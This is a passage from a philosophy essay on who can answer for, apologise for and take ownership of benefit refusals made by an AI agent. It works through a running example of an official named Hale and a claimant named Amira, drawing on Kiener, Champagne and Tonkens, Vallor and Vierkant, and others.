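Suppose the department promotes Hale. He now writes the agent's instructions, decides which claims it must pass to a person, and reads thirty finished files a week. The agent refuses Amira's claim because her doctor wrote that she "may manage some part-time work", although under the scheme's rules two hours of work on a good day should not count against her.

Hale satisfies the obligation clause, since anyone who runs such a system has to guard against wrongful refusals. He also satisfies the causation clause, because the agent was working to his instructions and a contribution is enough under Kiener's account. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar point about a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander could not foresee the killing but chose whether to activate the weapon.

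In his old job, Hale contributed to each refusal if it took effect only when he signed it. But if the software printed his name on every letter whatever he did, he was more like the passenger in the lorry. A department could therefore put a name on its letters without giving claimants anyone who is answerable for the refusals, even by Kiener's generous standard.

In his new job, Hale can tell Amira that the agent has cut the wait for a decision from nine months to one and makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. He can also tell her that he had instructed it not to count occasional work against people, that it followed that instruction in the files he read, and that he has now rewritten the instruction and reopened her claim. These are his own reasons for what he did, and they may satisfy her.

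Strict moral answerability fits this case well. He cannot tell Amira why two hours of work seemed to outweigh everything else in the letter, because it never seemed so to him. But no one could have justified the refusal to her, because there was no good reason for it. An official who had made the same mistake could at best have explained how he came to make it.

### When the refusal was right

Now suppose the agent was right, because Amira's condition falls just short of what the scheme requires. The causation clause is satisfied as before. But Kiener's examples of harm from AI include cars that hit pedestrians, hiring software that discriminates, and medical systems that misdiagnose patients, all of which ought not to have happened. It was Hale's job to see that the agent issued correct refusals, so he had no obligation to guard against them. If a correct refusal is not the kind of harm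 he had to guard against, strict moral answerability gives Amira no claim to an answer. Since Kiener's condition for answerability is only sufficient, she may have a claim on some other basis, such as Darwall's view that any authority must be open to justification to the people subject to it, but Kiener's argument would not support that claim.

One reply is that a correct refusal can still do the relevant kind of harm. The scheme exists to prevent hardship among disabled people, and someone just outside its rules may have as much trouble paying for heating as someone just inside them. The department had some reason to help Amira, though the rules outweighed it. Gardner's claim fits this case better than the lorry case, because he held that a reason persists even when someone was justified in not acting on it. The next best way to act on that reason might be to explain to her why the rules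 stop where they do and tell her what else she can apply for. The professor's case supports this reply, since her student can demand an answer even if the agent was right to turn him away.

This is a decent argument about benefits, but it doesn't extend to sentencing. A court that correctly imprisons a violent man had no duty to prevent his imprisonment, yet most people would say that he especially should hear its reasons. His claim to them seems to come from the court's power over him, not from any harm it had to prevent.

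Defining the harm instead as being refused without any person having considered the claim would assume that claimants have a right to a human decider, which the second-personal argument was meant to prove. On that definition, Hale would have contributed to the harm in every case the agent decided alone, and not through bad luck, since the system was designed to work that way. Defining the harm as getting no answer would also be circular, because Amira would then be owed an answer because not getting one harms her.

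Kiener has a more practical reply. Neither Amira nor Hale knows whether the refusal was right until somebody looks into it, and Kiener points out that people often demand answers in order to find out whether others met their obligations. A department that accepted a duty to answer for wrongful refusals would therefore have to hear everyone with a plausible complaint. But if the refusal turned out to be right, Amira would learn only that Hale had no harm to answer for.

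Hale could do more than that by working out for himself why she does not qualify. Unless the reason is a fixed rule he can read out, he will have to use his own judgment, and so will begin to assess her claim. This review may or may not make the refusal his own decision.

### Ministers and parents

People often accept answers from someone who did not make the decision. A minister answers in parliament for officials she has never met. By Kun's test, this can be real accountability, because parliament can ask her for information, discuss it with her and punish her politically. But the minister can usually get reasons from the person who did make the decision. When a member of parliament asks why a constituent lost her benefit, the minister's staff can ask the official who stopped it. The minister can then pass on the official's reasons and either defend them or say they were wrong.

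Baum and colleagues describe the same difference in management. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if his answer shows that he doesn't. They argue that she can't reliably do this with an AI agent. Hale can question his agent, and it will reply fluently, but the reasons it gives may have had no influence on Amira's score.

Officials also die, resign and forget. If the official who stopped the benefit had died the following day, the minister would have only the file, and would be in much the same position as Hale, who also has a file. But people would see the official's death as a misfortune that left the constituent without a full answer. If a government made every official unreachable as soon as he had made a decision, people would not be satisfied to hear that the minister was still available.

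Parents are another common comparison. When a ten-year-old breaks a neighbour's window, his father may pay for it and answer for having let him play there. He will probably also make the boy go round and explain himself. If a two-year-old breaks it, the neighbour can get only the father's account of how he was watching the child, and cannot reasonably want more. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* suggests that people may treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. If today's agents are like the two-year-old, perhaps Hale's account of his supervision is all that Amira can reasonably want.

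The father's answer is enough because the toddler was not making a decision about the neighbour. If a father let his toddler decide disability claims, the people refused would not be satisfied to hear how closely he had watched the child. They would want to know why anyone had let a toddler decide, and then want someone to decide their claims. The better the agent is at assessing claims, the less it resembles a toddler, but a better assessment still doesn't give Hale any reasons of his own for refusing Amira.

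### The deployment and the decision

There is a good case that Hale's answer is enough. He is a named person who accepts that Amira is entitled to ask, and he can defend the system and correct it. Many people refused by human officials get less. An official who has handled thousands of claims may not remember a particular one, and if he does, his account of his reasons may be wrong. Hale's answer may also be more useful, because a change to the agent's instructions affects everyone who applies after Amira. Kiener thinks the driver who answers the parents respects their dignity by treating them as people whose claims count simply because they make them. This is close to Darwall's recognition respect, and Hale can show it to Amira without having decided anything about her, so anyone who says she needs more has to explain what else she needs.

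The case against begins with Kiener's definition, which ties an answer to the reasons for one's own conduct. Hale can give his reasons for adopting the agent's instructions, supervising it and letting it run, but Amira asked why she was refused. If the next claimant, a man with epilepsy, asked why he was refused, Hale could give him the same account of the waiting times, the error rate and the thirty files a week. An account that would serve for every claimant the agent refused that day does not tell any of them why they were refused.

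The lorry driver's answer doesn't have this fault. The parents want to know how he came to hit their child, and by describing how he drove, he can tell them as much as anyone can. Kiener argues from an accident, where only the driver's conduct needs justifying, to an AI agent's decision, where the decision needs justifying too. This difference is hard to see in his examples because most of them are crashes.

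Both sides are partly right. Amira can be entitled to question Hale, and he owes her an answer for the deployment. That does not mean he can answer for the decision, and a department misleads her if it presents his answer for the deployment as an answer for the decision. How much of the decision he can answer for depends on how much of it his instructions settled. If they exclude anyone who can walk 50 metres unaided, and Amira can, his reasons for adopting that rule are nearly all the reasons for refusing her. If they only require weighing the medical evidence, he has hardly any reasons to offer about her.

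Hale could therefore bring the two closer together by writing more detailed instructions, which would leave less for the agent to decide, but he could never close the gap completely. Baum and colleagues argue that no agenda can be a complete list of rules, because a fact that counts against something in one case may count in its favour in another. The agent will always have to weigh some facts, most of all in close cases like Amira's.

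## Taking responsibility afterwards: blame, apology and forgiveness

Suppose Hale sends Amira a second letter saying, "I take full responsibility for this decision." Ministers and chief executives often say this, and it isn't obvious what it achieves. If Hale is only reporting that he is already responsible, saying so doesn't make him any more responsible. But some statements change the facts. A patient's consent can make an operation permissible, and a promise to feed a neighbour's cat creates a duty to feed it. If taking responsibility works like this, a department could give every claimant somebody to question, blame and forgive just by finding an employee willing to say the words.

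### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013) made a proposal of this kind for military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, in response to Sparrow's 2007 argument about robots that choose their own ends but feel nothing. Suppose such a robot kills soldiers who are clearly surrendering. Blaming a programmer seems unfair, because the robot made its own decision, and punishing the robot is pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow allows that people could insist on blaming the officer who ordered the robot's use, but they would then sometimes hold her entirely responsible for things she could not control (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

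Champagne and Tonkens think this is fair if the officer accepts the responsibility in advance. A general or president would sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the robots did, as a condition of holding the post. Her agreement would be enough to connect her to a particular killing, just as agreement among speakers is enough to connect the word "chair" to chairs. In return, she would get the prestige of high office. They argue that people already accept similar arrangements. Patients who consent to a procedure take on some responsibility for its risks, and a ship's captain accepts blame for her officers' conduct even when nobody can trace it to anything she did.

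The proposal is attractive in practice because a commander who expects to be punished for what a robot does has a strong reason to test it first. Champagne and Tonkens say that if nobody will agree to be held responsible, nobody should deploy the robots. They don't endorse such weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would agree.

Champagne and Tonkens would also give the commander credit for anything good the robots did, which seems odd. If a robot carried a wounded child to safety while the commander was asleep, few people would admire her for it, whatever she had signed. Champagne and Tonkens concede that transferring credit is less intuitive than transferring blame, but it is hard to see why blame should be any easier to transfer.

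### Blame without fault

Kiener argued in 2022 that blame cannot be transferred in this way. Philosophers describe blame as a negative moral judgment, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in a relationship in response to someone's behavior. In his view, each of these must respond to a fault, since otherwise nothing would distinguish blame from sadness or disappointment. If the commander took every care, her signature cannot make it fitting to blame her, just as nobody becomes a fitting object of hatred by declaring that he deserves it. If she was careless, she is to blame whether or not she signed. Kiener thinks the same holds for punishment, because a criminal conviction condemns the person convicted.

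Champagne and Tonkens might fall back on strict liability, which exists in criminal law too. Kiener replies that the law mostly uses it for minor offences that carry little stigma, and usually places the burden on those who gain most from a risky activity. Neither applies to a commander held responsible for a massacre, since the offence is grave and she is not the main beneficiary of the war. Her consent to being held responsible might make the burden fairer, but she gives it only once, when she takes the post, before she can know what the robots will do. She would have more control if she could accept or decline responsibility as events unfolded, but if she declined, the responsibility gap would remain.

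This second objection is weaker than the first, which holds however freely the commander signs. Champagne and Tonkens could answer the second by letting her decide before every mission whether to sign. If she declined, the robots would stay in storage and there would be no killing to answer for.

*Blameworthiness Without Culpability* disputes the premise that blame requires fault. In one of its examples, Joe backs slowly out of his driveway and hits his neighbour's dog, which has just jumped a fence and has never been loose before. In another, Kelly is looking after a neighbour's son, Billy, when he slips beside her pool and bumps his head. She gives him an ice pack and watches him for hours without seeing anything wrong, but he dies that day of bleeding around the brain. Kelly did nothing wrong, yet Billy's mother may reasonably ask why she didn't take him to hospital, and Kelly ought to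 answer.

The paper explains this by distinguishing three things people can do when they blame someone: identify her as the person who did something, call for a response from her, and judge that she acted wrongly. Alice does the first two when she blames Kelly, but she judges Kelly only provisionally and leaves it to her to rebut the judgment. This seems true to how people talk after accidents, and it means that Amira need not prove Hale was at fault before she confronts him.

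It doesn't justify the blank check, though. Kelly has to answer because of her part in what happened, and she would have to even if she had never declared anything. The paper also accepts that Mary's resentment of Joe would be understandable but inappropriate. It still calls her attitude blame, but this kind of blame lacks the accusation Kiener has in mind, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "blame".

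Amira can fittingly resent Hale for reading thirty files a week when he had time for a hundred, or the director for caring so much about speed that nobody looked at her claim. But she can't fittingly resent either of them for thinking that two hours of work on a good day mattered more than her pain, because neither of them thought so. If Hale writes "Blame me", she may be touched by the offer, but it doesn't change what he thought.

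### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener thinks people can nevertheless make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, even after the harm is done. In his view, they then owe those with standing to ask an explanation of what happened, and often also take on duties to apologise, to see how the injured person is getting on, and to prevent a repetition.

Kiener's main argument compares the power to make oneself answerable with the power to promise. According to the philosopher David Owens, people have an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do, and promises serve that interest. If a friend has promised to help a man move house, he can hold her to it or let her off. She benefits too, because promising lets her give him something he wants. Kiener suggests that victims have a similar interest in other people's answerability. They want someone to owe them an explanation, because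 an explanation that nobody owes them leaves the harm looking like a natural misfortune or an item in an insurance company's files. They also want to decide when they have heard enough. If AI systems sometimes cause harm for which nobody is yet answerable, this interest can be served only if someone can choose to become answerable.

Kiener also gives a contractualist argument for a power to take on answerability. T. M. Scanlon holds that correct moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement, and Gary Watson used this test to defend the power to promise. Kiener argues that the power to take on answerability passes the same test, because it serves victims and imposes no blame on the people who use it.

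Kiener argues that a victim's need may not be enough to create the duty without a declaration. A man may badly want his neighbour to be obliged to paint his house, but his wanting it does not oblige her. Even where a victim's need does create a duty to help, a declaration can make that duty more definite and let the victim know whom to ask.

Kiener restricts this power to people who were involved in building or using the system, because if a stranger claimed responsibility for a crash, the victims might find it insulting or suspect that he was shielding someone. An offer to take responsibility is worth more the closer a person was to the outcome and the more her contribution mattered. A clerk who posts the refusal letters is close to the outcome, but his contribution hardly matters, so Amira would gain little if he volunteered.

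This condition is easier to meet than the one for strict moral answerability, which requires a person to have caused the harm. But the power, as Kiener defends it, still covers only harm, so it may not help a claimant whom the agent refused correctly. With an ordinary promise, the department could give every refused claimant a right to meet someone who knows the system, whether or not the refusal was a mistake. But the department could promise an explanation and then find that there is none to give.

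Kiener admits that nobody may step forward, but he thinks people often have good reasons to do so, and sometimes a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could respond to it meaningfully. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that people regard failing to apologize after an accident as "the highest brutality". Institutions could also make answerability a condition of certain posts. Kiener considers this fairer than the blank check because answering is a much lighter burden than punishment.

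If a department did this, it would matter whom Hale made his promise to. Owens's theory gives control to the person who receives a promise. If Hale promised only his director that he would answer claimants, the director could release him and Amira would have no complaint against him. Hale would have to make the promise to her, or to claimants generally, to give her the control that Kiener describes.

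### An addressee who can be hurt

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) object that Kiener doesn't fully explain why it matters who takes the responsibility. They don't think the special problem with AI is that people cannot know or control what it does, since people often don't know why they themselves acted and others still hold them responsible. Vallor and Vierkant justify holding people responsible by its effects. They argue that being a responsible agent is a skill, like riding a mountain bike, rather than a fixed trait, like lactose intolerance. People keep up this skill partly because others react when they behave badly, and those reactions work because they can hurt.

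Vallor and Vierkant give the example of a doctor who misses a disease, leaving her patient permanently disabled. She may have no idea why she missed it, but both of them know that she must answer for it. He had his health at stake, and she had her reputation, confidence and livelihood. His distress may make her quicker to consult a colleague next time. In a second case, an automated system makes the same mistake, and the nearest medical professional is one of a team who check samples of its results. She has never met the patient, and it is unclear why she, rather than the engineer who built the model, should face him. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, because nobody the patient trusted has to face his reaction.

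In a third version, one doctor invented, built and deployed the system alone. She knows no more than the team about why it made a mistake about this patient, but she plainly must answer to the patient. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that dividing the work among many people causes the gap. If so, a department can narrow it. Hale, with his thirty files a week, is rather like the member of the checking team. If the department gave him real authority over the system and told claimants from the start that they could come to him, he would be more like the inventor.

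However, the inventor can't tell the patient why the system chose the wrong disease, and Vallor and Vierkant don't think she has to. They point out that an injured person may care less about explanations than about an apology, a remedy or a reform. That is plausible for a misdiagnosis, which nobody needs to justify because it was an error, but less plausible for a benefit refusal that the department intends to enforce. Amira, for example, may be glad that her letter upset Hale and still want to know what justified refusing her.

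### Consent and scapegoats

It also isn't enough that the stand-in can be hurt. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Ten years ago she could have called someone and argued his case, but now she can only read out what the automated system has decided. If he shouts at her, she may well be upset, but the shouting achieves nothing and both of them know it is unfair. Vallor and Vierkant think the arrangement harms her too, because it stops her from acting responsibly when the situation calls for it. Hale was in much the same position when he signed 400 letters a day.

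Champagne and Tonkens compare their proposal to scapegoating. The proposal and scapegoating both blame someone with no other connection to the act, but Champagne and Tonkens believe that scapegoating is objectionable because the victim is chosen arbitrarily, and that consent removes this objection. Consent doesn't remove every objection. Suppose a company pays a junior accountant to confess to a fraud that its directors committed. He volunteered and is paid well, but he is still a scapegoat. The investors now believe something false about him, and the directors have escaped blame. If the department arranged for claimants to blame Hale for the agent's judgments, it would mislead them in a similar way, and might distract them from whoever bought the system.

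Consent also counts for less from someone lower down an organisation. A general who signs up in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robots do has prestige and can keep them in storage. An official in Hale's old job has neither the prestige nor that kind of control, and may have signed because he needed the salary.

Kiener's version is safer because answering for something doesn't imply that one was at fault. The stand-in is there to be talked to, and he can truthfully say that he was careful and that somebody else chose the system. Claimants won't always separate the two, and someone who opens angry letters all day will suffer even if nobody formally blames him. A department that appoints him should tell claimants exactly what he did and should not let his answers replace the director's. It shouldn't give him the job if he has no power to change anything.

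### What a stand-in can apologise for

A person can have good reason to apologise for more than she is to blame for. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, imagines two truck drivers who are equally late in having their brakes checked. One kills a child who runs into the road, and the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks they deserve equal blame. But if the first driver told himself, truthfully, that thousands of people are just as negligent every day and left it at that, we would be appalled.

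Wolf describes a virtue that has no name. People who have it readily accept the effects of their actions as part of their own story, and offer more because of those effects than a bystander could fairly demand. They offer to pay for a vase they broke even if it is unclear that they were at fault. The virtue may also lead a parent to pay for a vase her child broke, or the head of an agency to offer to take the blame for harm that the agency's practices caused. Wolf adds that taking more responsibility is not always better. It would be puzzling if someone who merely saw the vase break offered to pay for it.

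The agency head closely resembles Amira's director. A director who told her that every large system makes some mistakes would show the same detachment as the truck driver. But Wolf regards the virtue as akin to generosity, which means giving more than justice requires, and Amira wants an acknowledgement she can insist on, whether or not the official is unusually generous. A promise to answer helps because it turns what began as generosity into something Hale owes her.

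What Hale can truthfully say depends on his part in the refusal. "I'm sorry I refused you" would be false, and anyone could say "I'm sorry to hear about your refusal." *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* suggests a middle course in the case of the dog, where Joe should say he is sorry he hit it, not merely sorry it got hurt. If the agent wrongly refused Amira, Hale can say he is sorry the system he runs did this to her. That acknowledges his part without claiming he made the judgment.

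He might also try to apologise on behalf of whoever did refuse her. In *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Edlich and Vandieken explain that a representative temporarily takes over another person's position and acts on that person's rights and duties, as a spokesperson takes over the duty to answer questions. In one example, Laura insults and pushes her neighbour Alfred, and her partner Trish apologises to him on Laura's behalf. Trish can do this only if Laura herself has the standing to apologise, because Trish's standing derives from Laura's.

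If AI agents aren't moral agents, Hale can't apologise on behalf of the one that refused Amira. It would owe her no apology, so there would be no duty for him to take over.

The department, by contrast, may be able to apologise. Wringe (2024), in *Who Are "We" to Apologize?*, agrees with the philosopher Andrew I. Cohen that collective agents, such as companies and states, can apologise for their wrongs and sometimes should. If they are right, Hale can deliver the department's apology, provided it has authorised him. But Holder (2017), in *Whose Wrong Is It Anyway?*, points out that when officials apologise publicly, it is usually unclear whom they speak for, partly because it is unclear whose action they are apologising for. In a letter that begins "We apologise", "we" might mean Hale's team, the department, or the government that wrote the rules.

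Amira has a practical reason to ask whether Hale is apologising for himself or for the department. *The Apologetic Stance* lists features that any theory of apology has to explain, including that an apology, once made, stays in place and gives the victim a reason to resent the wrongdoer less. If Hale apologises on Monday and the department's lawyers defend the same refusal on Thursday, Amira has only Hale's own regret. He can give a lasting apology from the department only if he has the power to commit the department to what he says.

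If the refusal was correct, the department may have no reason to apologise for the result. Someone who accepts the second-personal argument would say that the department still wronged her by leaving the judgment to a machine. Hale could apologise for that, but the agent will refuse other people in the same way tomorrow. The department can't sincerely apologise while it keeps the system as it is, because it intends to repeat what it is apologising for.

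### Whom Amira could forgive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* describes forgiveness as a relation between a wrongdoer and a wronged party. A main question for philosophers is who has the standing to forgive. Scarre, in *Who Is Entitled to Forgive?*, holds that nobody may forgive on a victim's behalf, because this usurps a right that is hers alone, but he thinks third parties can sometimes offer forgiveness of their own. Pettigrove (2009) also rejects the common assumption that only victims can forgive, as does MacLachlan, who discusses the example of Lilly, who wants to forgive Sophia for what Sophia did to Robert. Edlich and Vandieken suggest how third-party forgiveness can work. Someone angry on a victim's behalf may give up that anger once the wrongdoer has made amends, even if the victim has not forgiven him.

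Amira's sister, who drove her to every medical appointment and is furious about the refusal, could therefore forgive the department on her own behalf. On Scarre's view, neither she nor an ombudsman who had settled the complaint could forgive it on Amira's behalf.

A stand-in raises the different question of whether one person can receive forgiveness for what another did. If Hale can deliver the department's apology, he can presumably also accept Amira's forgiveness on its behalf. As himself, he can accept it only for his own wrongs. If he shows her that his instructions were sensible and that he checked the results properly, he has given her an excuse, and she has no fault of his to forgive. If he skimmed the thirty files, she can forgive him for that, but not for the refusal. Declaring that he takes responsibility doesn't change this, because the declaration can't create a fault for her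 to blame or forgive.

People can forgive a wrongdoer without knowing who he is. A woman who finds a football among the glass from her broken window can forgive whichever boy kicked it. But no official read the letter from Amira's doctor, so if she pictures a tired official misreading it and forgives him, she is forgiving someone who doesn't exist. If she sees Hale's name at the bottom of the page, assumes he was responsible, and writes to say she bears him no grudge, he ought to tell her that he didn't make the decision. She may stop being angry about the refusal anyway, as people stop being angry about an illness, but she won't have forgiven anyone for it.

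## When reviewing a machine's decision makes it one's own

Suppose the department now has Hale review each refusal before it goes out. If he opens Amira's file, considers her doctor's letter and concludes that she doesn't qualify, it seems natural to say that he refused her, even though the AI agent had recommended it. He would no longer be a stand-in. She could ask him why the letter was not enough, and he could tell her what he made of it. But if he glances at the recommendation and clicks "approve", the refusal is his in name only and is still the agent's. Most reviews fall between these extremes.

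### Whose values the decision reflects

Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that an official can make the final decision, and be accountable for it, without really being its author. In the main example, a recruiter called Susan has many applications and one job to offer. If she read them all herself, her choice would reflect what she values in a candidate on her company's behalf. She wants a diverse staff, sometimes puts team spirit first, and is wary of workaholics. But she is short of time, so she uses a program that ranks the applicants, and she can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking without knowing what determined it, the company can still blame her for a careless hire. But the choice depends on values she never endorsed, so it is less attributable to her than if she had read the applications herself.

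It doesn't help if the program happens to value the same things as Susan. Zeiser thinks Susan needs some insight into what the program values, because otherwise the match is a coincidence. Hale might likewise say truthfully that he would have refused Amira too, but that doesn't mean he was the one who refused her.

Zeiser considers letting users inspect the program's values and endorse them, letting users adjust the program to their own values, and confining it to facts. Adjustment suits Susan better than Hale. Two claimants with the same condition should get the same answer whichever official opens the file, so Hale has to endorse the agent's application of the scheme's rules rather than adjust it to his own tastes. Confining the agent to facts is hard. A program that labels a mole "potentially cancerous" leaves the treatment to the doctor, but its developers have already chosen what to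 count and which data to use. Even an agent that only summarised files might turn "may manage some part-time work" into "has some capacity for work". Hale could weigh that summary carefully without judging what Amira's doctor wrote.

Zeiser concludes that attributability probably comes in degrees. People already depend on scientists and witnesses whose value judgments they can't check, so nobody owns every part of a decision.

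### A reviewer who disagrees

A reviewer most needs to know the machine's reasons when he disagrees with it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a human resources manager, Herbert, who reads ten applications and puts April among the best three. The hiring system leaves her out of its top three and doesn't say why. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for preferring her, including her experience, her grades from Yale and a useful foreign language. The system may be biased against April because she is a Black woman, or it may have detected that people with exactly her strengths soon leave for better jobs. A watchdog has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden faults. Since he can't tell which explanation is true, Baum and colleagues say that it would be arbitrary for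 him to follow either the system or his own judgment.

Like Coeckelbergh, they hold that people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows a biased recommendation in good faith, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. If the recommendation came with reasons, he could find out whether his own assessment differed from it on a fact, such as how much experience she has, or on how much that fact should count.

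Telling Herbert which fact would have changed the result may not be enough. In another version of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. If Herbert were told this, he still wouldn't know whether the system had counted the bribe against her or merely stopped counting her degree in her favour.

"Arbitrary" is too strong for some of these cases, because Herbert could compare the system's record with his own. Baum and colleagues accept this, but reply that the two records may be equally good, or hard to establish. Even a clear difference would only help Herbert pick the right candidate. Suppose Hale reads Amira's file, thinks she qualifies, and signs the refusal anyway because the agent is right more often than he is. This may be a sensible way to avoid mistakes. But when she asks why he refused her, he will have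 to say that he thought she qualified, and he can only give a reason for deferring to the agent, not one of his own for refusing her.

Baum and colleagues want the system to give its actual reasons. Herbert needs them to work out whether he or the system is mistaken, but Hale may not always need them to make a refusal his own. If the agent writes that Amira can walk 200 metres, and Hale checks the evidence and concludes that this disqualifies her, it becomes his reason for refusing her, even if her score depended on something else. An official who tests the reason a language model gives, instead of repeating it, can therefore offer a genuine justification even if the model's account of itself is unreliable.

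### Vouching for a machine

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain what is missing if Hale only passes on the agent's statements. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting a claim is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim and accepting what follows from it. A parrot can learn to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red, and the squawk is then evidence of something red, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. But the parrot hasn't claimed anything, and nobody can hold it to account for being wrong. Sparrow and Flenady think AI systems are in the same position because they are not moral agents. On this view, a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people take responsibility for it by vouching for it.

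If someone vouches for a machine and answers a challenge with only "the machine said so", she has given an excuse, not a justification. But she doesn't need to explain fully how the machine works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has watched it over time and found it reliable. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that it can be unjust to hold people to claims they could not stand behind, as the department did when it put Hale's name on 400 decisions a day.

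The argument depends on the disputed premise that machines can't be moral agents, and it makes vouching fairly easy. Hale could study the agent for a year, find that 98 in every 100 of its refusals were correct, and honestly vouch for it. He would then have good grounds for believing that Amira doesn't qualify, but he would have the same grounds for believing it of everyone else the agent refused. A doctor can rely on a blood test on such general grounds, without understanding the chemistry, because no patient asks her to justify a cholesterol level. But the decision to refuse Amira does need justifying, because it depends on how much her pain ought to count.

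### Control without judgment

Zeiser wants decision-makers to be able to endorse the values in the systems they use. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, objects that this isn't enough, because somebody must actually have made the judgment. Walton describes a recruiter whose firm gives her a shortlist from a system that predicts which applicants will be "high performers". She can override it whenever she likes, and the firm can say who signed off each decision. If asked, she would defend hiring high performers. But nobody at the firm ever considered whether what the system predicts is what the firm should want for this job, so despite her control, she may never have exercised judgment about what the ranking was for.

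Walton contrasts her with a doctor who uses AI to draft her appointment notes and signs them quickly. The doctor's profession worked out the standards for such notes, and she accepted them when she joined it. She also checks each draft against what happened in the appointment. The firm's definition of merit came with the software it bought.

According to Walton, someone must exercise judgment at all five of these points: choosing what the system is for, setting the standard for its outputs, checking them, accepting them, and standing behind the result. This proposal, from one independent researcher's preprint, seems too strict. If Parliament had passed the benefit rules without much thought, an official who carefully applied them to Amira would still have refused her. The distinction between being ready to judge and actually judging doesn't depend on the list and is more persuasive. For example,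 a member of Parliament who would have opposed a bill but missed the vote did not vote against it.

### What a review has to include

These arguments suggest five conditions for making a machine's recommendation one's own. The reviewer needs access to the file, reasons he can state and accept, real power to decide otherwise, time to use that power, and willingness to stand by the result. Susienka similarly requires the decider to endorse this judgment for this person, and the law has its own tests of meaningful human involvement. Hale can meet each condition to varying degrees.

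| Condition | Hale barely meets it | Hale meets it well |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the file | He sees the agent's score and summary | He reads the doctor's letter and can ask Amira for more |
| Reasons | He can repeat the agent's reason | He has checked the reason and thinks it justifies the refusal |
| Power to decide otherwise | He can overrule the agent if a manager agrees | He can grant the claim as easily as refuse it |
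| Time | He has 72 seconds | He has as long as the file needs |
| Willingness to stand by the result | He lets the department use his name | He expects to defend the refusal to Amira |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a similar set of conditions for people who supervise AI: power over the system's effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. They too treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they don't count "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work. A reviewer can also have less power in practice than he has formally. If he has to file a report each time he overrules the system, he may let a bad output through because he doubts he could explain himself. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable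 and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose are meant to reduce risk, which doesn't always require a judgment about each person. Hale could meet them by noticing that refusals had doubled and stopping the system, without ever thinking about Amira. To make her refusal his own, he also needs reasons for it.

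Doing well on one condition doesn't make up for failing another. Hale could spend a whole afternoon on the agent's summary and still not have read the letter. But he can own part of a decision. If he weighs the medical evidence himself and trusts the agent to add up Amira's savings, he can answer for the judgment about her disability and vouch for the sum.

A second official's signature would add little if she saw no more than Hale did. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) predicts that giving the person who authorises a decision better access to its grounds will improve accountability more than adding nominal approval. Disclosing in the letter that the department used AI wouldn't be enough either, because, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out, disclosure can't determine who understands a judgment, endorses it and answers for it.

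### Seventy-two seconds a file

In his original job, Hale has 72 seconds for each of the 400 decisions in his eight-hour day. If Amira's file has forty pages, he has less than two seconds a page. He could read a short summary and check that the letter has the right name on it.

Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes. This is a reasonable assumption, since law students in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) took 14.1 minutes on average to check a debt case against written guidelines. Hale could then review 24 files a day, or 6 per cent of the total. Reviewing all 400 in a day would take 17 officials. Even 24 is optimistic, because Hale also has to answer the people he refuses. If two of them each talk to him for half an hour, he can review only 21.

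Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this general constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers either leave some items unread or read each one less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time for each application search less and grant more. For Hale, the quickest course is to agree with the agent.

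The department could have him read 24 files chosen at random. He would learn something about how well the agent works, but the other 376 decisions would still be the agent's alone. The department could instead let the agent pick the 24 files it finds most doubtful, but then the agent would decide who gets a human decision. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which deals with public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which managers make a real choice, but only among applicants whom an AI system ranked highly enough. The rest are excluded before any human sees them. Amira's score of 57 was close to the cut-off, so the agent might send her file to Hale. If the agent misread another claimant's file and gave her a score of 20, it probably would not send him that file.

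It would be better to divide the work by the kind of decision. The agent could handle all approvals, along with refusals that only apply a fixed limit, while officials review the refusals that judge a person's condition. Suppose 240 of the 400 decisions are approvals, and 100 of the 160 refusals apply fixed limits. The remaining 60 refusals need 20 hours of review, so three officials could do the work instead of 17.

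If the department had only Hale, 36 of those 60 people would have to wait each day, and the queue would keep growing. Better tools could help. Worledge and colleagues found that law students reviewed requirements more accurately, and in about a quarter less time, with an AI assistant that cited passages in the file. At that speed Hale could manage 32 files a day. The department would still have to hire more people, or admit to the remaining claimants that no person had judged their claims.

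A reviewer who already knows the case doesn't always need twenty minutes. Walton's doctor can sign a note quickly because she was there when the patient described the symptoms. If Hale had interviewed Amira that morning, 72 seconds might have been enough to confirm what he already thought.

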